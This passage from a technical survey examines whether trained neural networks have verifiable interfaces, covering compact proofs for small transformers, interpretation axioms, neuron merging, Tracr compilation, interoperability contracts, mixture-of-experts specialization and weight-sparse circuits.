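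The three facts work much like interfaces. If somebody changed how the head distributes its attention and the first fact stayed true, the other two wouldn't need to be checked again. Nobody specified these facts before training, so they are a counterexample to premise 4, at least for a very small network. But the division into attention, copying and direct path follows from the transformer's architecture, which people designed. Only the three facts came from studying the weights.

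### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. One of them uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them repeated. It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers and bound the parts separately. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

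| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction addresses a common loss of information that comes from minimizing each part's contribution separately. Suppose two parts contribute −10y and 10y to the right answer's lead, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are −10 and 0, which add to −10, because the first requires y to be 1 and the second requires it to be 0. Moving the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking the minimums avoids this. A cruder bound on the direct path did much worse, guaranteeing the right answer for only about 57 of the 16.8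 million lists.

Software proofs usually don't have this problem. The postcondition of total(a, n) gives the exact sum, so a proof about mean loses nothing by using it in place of the code. In these networks, each condition only approximates what the part does, so the proof has to allow for the difference. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantees were better for networks that matched the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length.

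The main obstacle the researchers name is "compounding structureless errors". The table of attention scores, for example, is the product of several matrices. One simple pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so a proof can safely replace the table with this pattern and a small error. To save more work, the researchers tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. The individual errors were small, but the researchers didn't know how these errors combined and had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became trivial.

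Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a better understanding of the network wouldn't remove the problem. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens, though such estimates wouldn't be proofs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes similar estimates for networks with random weights, but describes trained networks as a key challenge that will probably require access to the training process.

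### Proofs as tests of explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer. These networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

One verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It counts the real network's answer to an input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible difference. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it wrong, just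 as a bad guess at a loop invariant can't make an incorrect program pass verification.

Because of a symmetry in the explanation, one run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 inputs. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. Of the 100 networks, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, but about 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation.

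An earlier explanation did worse, with a guarantee of 0% for every network. Its proposers had supported it with interventions on the network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true. Wu and colleagues admit that a poor guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, since their way of turning the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats compact proofs mainly as a way to assess explanations.

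Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on an MLP, which the networks that find the largest number don't have. Their one-layer transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo 59 and has roughly 200,000 weights. They found that its MLP approximates integrals of the form

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve.

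This explanation makes it possible to bound the error without testing any inputs. The non-linear part of the curve has a slope of at most 2, so a rectangle of width w centred on its neuron's point misses the true area by at most w²/2. Adding up these maximum errors for all the rectangles gives a limit that holds for all a, b and c. But the limit was 48–70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, whereas the actual error was 3–5%. Yip and colleagues didn't turn this limit into a guarantee about the whole network's accuracy.

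### Axioms for an interpretation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* asks for less certainty but checks the intermediate steps more directly. It divides a network into components that run in sequence, and requires the explanation to have a matching step for each. A function α translates activations into the terms of the explanation, and a function γ translates back. Four axioms then say what has to match, except on a share ε of inputs:

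| | Internal values match after translation | Output stays the same after replacement by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |
| All components up to a given point | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |

Axioms 2 and 4 concern single components, and axioms 1 and 3 concern their composition. If axiom 2 held exactly on every input, axiom 1 would follow by induction, and the steps would chain as refinement mappings do. In practice the errors of the separate steps can add up, so the composition needs its own check. Tests of causal abstraction usually compare only outputs, so they don't check axioms 1 and 2.

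The main example is a two-layer transformer with roughly 400,000 weights that solves 2-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" true. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 choices to try.

The first layer appears to parse the formula into a list of clauses. In the second, 34 neurons each respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments of true and false to their variables, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. The researchers described the neurons in two ways, with a simple list of the assignments that activate each one and with decision trees. The simple description gave the wrong pattern of active neurons on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. But it was better at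 predicting the final answer, with errors on at most 0.3% of formulas instead of 1.3%. A test of outputs alone would therefore have favoured the description that is less accurate about the neurons.

These checks give statistical evidence rather than proof. The list of clauses matched on all 80,000 test formulas, which shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.004% for formulas generated in the same way. The researchers also used a solver to check whether the neuron descriptions could handle every 2-SAT formula, but this tests the descriptions rather than the network.

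### Merging neurons

Some methods find structure that nobody has to interpret. If two neurons always have the same activation, one of them can replace both. Suppose both compute ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), and the next layer multiplies their activations by 3 and 4. Deleting one neuron and multiplying the other's activation by 7 gives the same result.

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) extends this to whole networks. Neurons can merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group of merged neurons in the layer before. For example, if neurons p and q always have the same output, a neuron that weights them 1 and 4 gets the same total input from them as one that weights them 2 and 3. The smaller network is provably equivalent to the original. But nothing in training makes these totals match exactly, so exact merges are probably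 rare.

*DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons whose activations are close on a dataset, but this doesn't by itself limit the error on other inputs. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) addresses such errors by combining the original and reduced networks into one that computes the difference between their outputs. A verifier can then bound that difference.

Another option is to merge neurons in a way that can only raise the network's output, as in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019). Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a network adds ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + 2.1x₂). Keeping the larger of each pair of weights gives 2 × ReLU(x₁ + 2.1x₂), which is never smaller than the original output. The merged network never exceeds 6.2, so neither does the original, whose true maximum is 6.1. This is enough to prove a limit of 7, but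 proving a limit of 6.15 would need a more accurate merged network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for networks that replace the merged neurons with a range of possible values, so a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original.

Like a refinement mapping, each of these relations lets a proof about one system serve as a proof about another. But they make the network smaller without dividing it into parts, and the verifier still treats the smaller network as one block.

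### Larger networks

Verifiers can also prove things about a circuit, a part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in image classifiers whose output stays close to the whole network's for every small change to given pictures. In a network that reads handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits found by testing on samples stayed close for all such changes. All of those found with the verifier α,β-CROWN did, and they were only slightly larger, but finding each one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Although the proof is about the circuit, it has to cover the whole network too, so using the circuit doesn't reduce the computation needed.

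Proofs get harder as networks and their inputs grow. Longer inputs soon make it impossible to try every case, more layers give errors more chances to build up, and wider vectors can loosen the bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies mechanisms in the neighbourhood of a given input, reports that wider vectors cause a gap of 30.2 percentage points in layer 1 of GPT-2. It has certified mechanisms across several layers only in a synthetic transformer with at most four layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) concludes that compact proofs and provable circuits are still limited to small models because proofs are hard to scale.

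The largest model with a proof of this kind appears to be the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied how it chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. He removed the model's normalisation, which simplifies proofs about it, then searched it for a small circuit that always made the right choice. The best candidate failed on one of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, he found an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

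So Somani changed the model further, replacing the attention pattern of the important head with a short program and retraining only the weights that carry information through that head. The resulting circuit consists of the token vectors, the first MLP and the new head. He proved that it chooses the right mark on 1,280 listed prompts, and still does so if every entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01. Running the circuit on the prompts would have been enough to establish the first claim, but the second needs a proof because it covers infinitely many changes.

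The guarantee doesn't extend to other prompts, and a solver found a short input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The model also has another way to do the task. Before Somani installed the program, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the two heads he had originally selected were switched off. He concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

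## Interfaces fixed before or during training

Somani got his proof by replacing part of a trained network with a short program. People can also design the modules before training, or build the whole network from a program. Premise 3, that a trained network contains no written interfaces or specifications, would be false of such networks, and nobody would have to recover any after training.

### Compiling a program into weights

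Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose instructions match what attention heads and MLPs can do. One example calculates, at every position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are "x". It uses two variables:

- is_x is 1 if the current token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
- frac_prevs is the average of is_x over the tokens so far.

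For the text "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and frac_prevs is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr makes an MLP that computes is_x and an attention head that averages is_x to get frac_prevs. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each variable. Every variable has its own dimensions throughout the network, and nothing else may use them.

This network passes all three tests. Removing the head removes frac_prevs and leaves is_x intact, so the head is separable. The MLP is encapsulated because it can affect the head only through is_x. The RASP program specifies what both variables must contain. Tracr also leaves out normalisation, which would otherwise let every variable affect the others. (Some compiled MLPs only approximate their functions, so a proof about those would need a bound on the error.)

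Reserving dimensions takes up space, so Lindner and colleagues tried to fit compiled networks into fewer. They kept the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that compresses the residual stream, with a penalty for departing from the original layers' outputs. The example above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means that they point the same way. The original stored each token's target position by setting one of several numbers to 1, whereas the compressed version used a single number. Gradient descent had changed the format of an internal interface even though the program's structure was built in and changing it was penalized.

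Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools on networks whose workings they already knew. They think nobody will ever compile a full language model this way, presumably because somebody would first have to write the program.

### Fixing what one layer means

A more modest plan is to fix the meaning of one layer and leave everything else to training. In a concept bottleneck model for identifying birds, the first part scores named concepts, such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", and the second part predicts the species from those scores alone. People label the concepts in the training photographs, and training penalises errors in both the concept scores and the predicted species.

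The second part depends on the first only through the scores, but this doesn't guarantee encapsulation, because a score is a real number and can carry more information than the concept. Suppose 0.91 and 0.97 both count as "red wings", but the first part gives 0.97 only to cardinals. The second part can then use the second decimal place to identify a cardinal. Training rewards this behaviour, which researchers call leakage, whenever the listed concepts aren't enough to determine the species. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this form of leakage but probably reduce accuracy, since ten rounded scores can distinguish at most 1,024 cases.

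*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) shows that networks can pass on information through an interface even when its agreed format doesn't cover that information. Each network received four independent facts, each with four possible values, and had to pass them on in a list of numbers before learning which fact the question would be about. Training fixed how the list should represent three of the facts and left the fourth open. The networks still passed on the fourth, each in its own way. When a network was given the list from a separately trained network, it got the three agreed facts right 95% of the time and the fourth 26% of the time, when guessing would score 25%.

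So the second half of each network relied on an encoding that the specification didn't mention, much as HBase relied on thread safety in Hadoop. The task required all four facts, so leakage was bound to happen here. A bird classifier needs leakage less, but ordinary training does nothing to prevent it.

### Publishing the contract first

Bagheri's larger aim is to let people train parts of networks separately and connect them later. A Neural Interoperability Protocol is a contract published before anyone trains a network to follow it. It defines the packets (lists of numbers) that cross a boundary, what they mean, which are valid, and what the networks on either side must do. Each developer chooses the architecture and training method.

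Suppose a packet has to convey a state s, the network that receives it then gets some further input c, and the right output is F(s, c). For every s, the contract defines a set Zₛ of valid packets. A producer conforms if every permitted input with state s leads to a packet in Zₛ. A consumer conforms if

for every s, every z in Zₛ and every permitted c: output(z, c) = F(s, c)

Any conforming producer then works with any conforming consumer. The argument is the same as for procedure calls, with "the packet is in Zₛ" as both the producer's postcondition and the consumer's precondition. This is probably the closest thing in the neural network literature to Parnas's idea of an interface.

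The experiments begin with a retrieval task of 192 cases and separately trained transformers with two blocks, a width of 16 and two attention heads. In such tasks, a network receives keys paired with values and must return the value for one key. To test an exchange, Bagheri replaces the recipient's own packet with another network's, unchanged, and runs the rest of the recipient. A score of 1 means the right answer is as probable as with the recipient's own packet, and 0 means it is only as probable as after a corrupted input.

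In the basic version, which used packets of four numbers, training penalized packets that didn't express the agreed meaning. Proper packets scored 0.98 on average, and corrupted ones scored 0.01. Without the penalty, the networks still did their own task well, but both kinds of packet scored 0.25, so agreeing on the size of the packet was not enough.

Another comparison used eight networks with 2,816 parameters each. All eight answered every question correctly on their own. Four had learned only the task, and four had also learned the agreed meaning of the packet:

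| Packet from a network trained on | Recipient trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Task only | 36% |
| Task only | Task and meaning | 21% |
| Task and meaning | Task only | 15% |
| Task and meaning | Task and meaning | 100% |

Bagheri used a two-step task to rule out the possibility that the packet merely contains the final answer. The producer computes m = (s + r₁) mod 4, and the consumer must return (m + r₂) mod 4, where r₂ arrives after the producer has finished. With s = 3 and r₁ = 2, m is 1, and the answer could still be 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on r₂. The score was 0.84 for proper packets and 0.05 for corrupted ones, so the consumers were carrying out the second step themselves.

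The contract must also specify where the boundary is. Taking the packet from the second block worked in two-block networks, but in four-block networks the average score fell to 0.69 and the lowest to 0.19, even when a network received its own packet. Defining the boundary by its role in the computation, rather than by block number, solved the problem. Parnas's warning against basing modules on a flowchart seems to apply here too.

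The largest tests used two designs of image network, ResNets and ConvNeXts, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. The recipient had to predict a number that depended on both the picture and a later query. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always answering zero, ConvNeXts scored 0.48 with their own packets and 0.36 with packets from ResNets. ResNets scored 0.39 with their own packets and 0.47 with packets from ConvNeXts. Replacing a part can therefore lower performance by a fair amount, or raise it if the new part is better.

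### Transfer and conformance

Bagheri distinguishes successful exchanges from conformance, which covers every valid packet and every permitted continuation. In one test, all 7,168 exchanges between eight networks gave the right answer. But when Bagheri wrote the packets by hand, with a 1 for the right value and 0 for the others, accuracy fell to 93.75%, even though a reader of the agreed meaning would expect such packets to work.

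A similar problem appeared with larger packets, which stored four facts for a later question. A fixed decoder defined each packet's meaning, but it didn't read everything in the packet. Removing the unread part raised the average squared error from 0.0085 to 0.0153, and randomising it raised the error to 0.0266. Swapping it with the corresponding part of another network's packet for the same fact made no detectable difference. The recipients apparently tolerated the variation that trained networks produce, but not variation in general.

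None of this proves that a network broke the contract, because Bagheri never established that the altered packets were valid. That is a fair defence of the networks, but it exposes a weakness in the contracts, because a proof can't assume a packet is valid if nobody can tell whether even the plainest packet is. Zₛ would need a definition that a verifier can use, such as "the number for the right value exceeds the others by at least 1". For networks this small, a tool like α,β-CROWN might then be able to check the consumer on the whole set. Bagheri didn't attempt such a proof.

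By the three tests, the boundary is encapsulated in form, since all the producer's information has to go through the packet. It is specified only to the extent that the contract covers it, and each side is an ordinary network with no internal interfaces. The separability test doesn't really apply, because the consumer can't do its task without a packet.

Someone also has to write the meanings, because training needs labels for them. These labels are easy to produce for keys and values but not for whatever passes through the middle of a language model. Bagheri concedes that if people can describe the exchanged information completely in symbols, a conventional software interface may be simpler and easier to verify. But the protocols are meant for information that people can't fully describe, and a proof needs that description.

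### Blocks without assigned roles

A mixture-of-experts model fixes the blocks but not their meanings. It replaces a layer's MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert not chosen. Unlike the other designs here, this one saves computation, and developers use it in many large language models.

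The evidence is mixed on whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialize by subject, with one for law and another for chemistry. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied three models on questions from many academic subjects. In each model, a small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing weight whatever the subject. These experts seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while the other experts handled knowledge of particular subjects.

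*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts do specialise, but in tasks narrower than whole subjects. It describes early experts that join pieces of words, middle ones that handle syntax, deeper ones that supply knowledge and late ones that enforce formatting. One expert in the model OLMoE responds to patent and legal citations. The two accounts are compatible if most experts specialise in an operation and a few in a particular field.

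How much experts specialise also depends on the model. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how much weight the router gave each expert on Hebrew and on English text. In a Qwen model, 56% of the experts received measurably more weight on one language than on the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that the neurons important for different fields overlap and are concentrated in a few experts, and that whole experts do not divide clearly by field.

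An expert that the router doesn't choose adds exactly zero for that token, which is useful for a proof about a single known input. A proof about all inputs would require establishing which experts the router can choose. The chosen experts also aren't encapsulated, because they read the whole residual stream and write back to it, so later layers can come to depend on any detail of what they write. An expert has no specification either, since a label like "legal citations" is attached only after someone has watched it work. Routing preferences alone don't establish that experts are separable.

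### Forcing most weights to zero

Training can also encourage simple structure without fixing any parts. The penalties on long connections and the noise in the earlier experiments did this in small networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule to language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

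They then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with every other component frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact network badly hurt performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

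One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, as in Somani's experiment. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the matching closing mark.

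This circuit is separable, but it may not be encapsulated. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could still matter on some inputs, so a proof would have to deal with them. Even so, 41 is far fewer than usual, since a single MLP neuron in an ordinary transformer of width 4,096 has 8,192 connections. A proof can ignore the zero weights, just as it can ignore the missing connections between the modules that Soligo and colleagues trained. Filan and colleagues trained networks for clusterability with little loss of accuracy, but a proof would still need bounds on the weak connections between the resulting clusters.

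A second circuit shows that a readable mechanism can still be wrong. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose it outputs two if the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the circuit gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the circuit outputs one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then found it in the full network and in ordinary networks of similar ability. Python's rules supplied the specification, and the circuit helped to find inputs on which the network violates it.

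This circuit was also much harder to isolate. Its 6 main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some components left out of the description have another 1,217. At a finer scale, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Nothing inside the network is specified in advance, so these explanations still come from studying it after training.

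Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

Researchers have begun to train sparse models as stand-ins for ordinary ones, with maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark. They then translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. This suggests that the two models represent the mark in related ways. But a proof about the sparse model would cover the ordinary one only if somebody also bounded the difference between their outputs on every permitted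 input.
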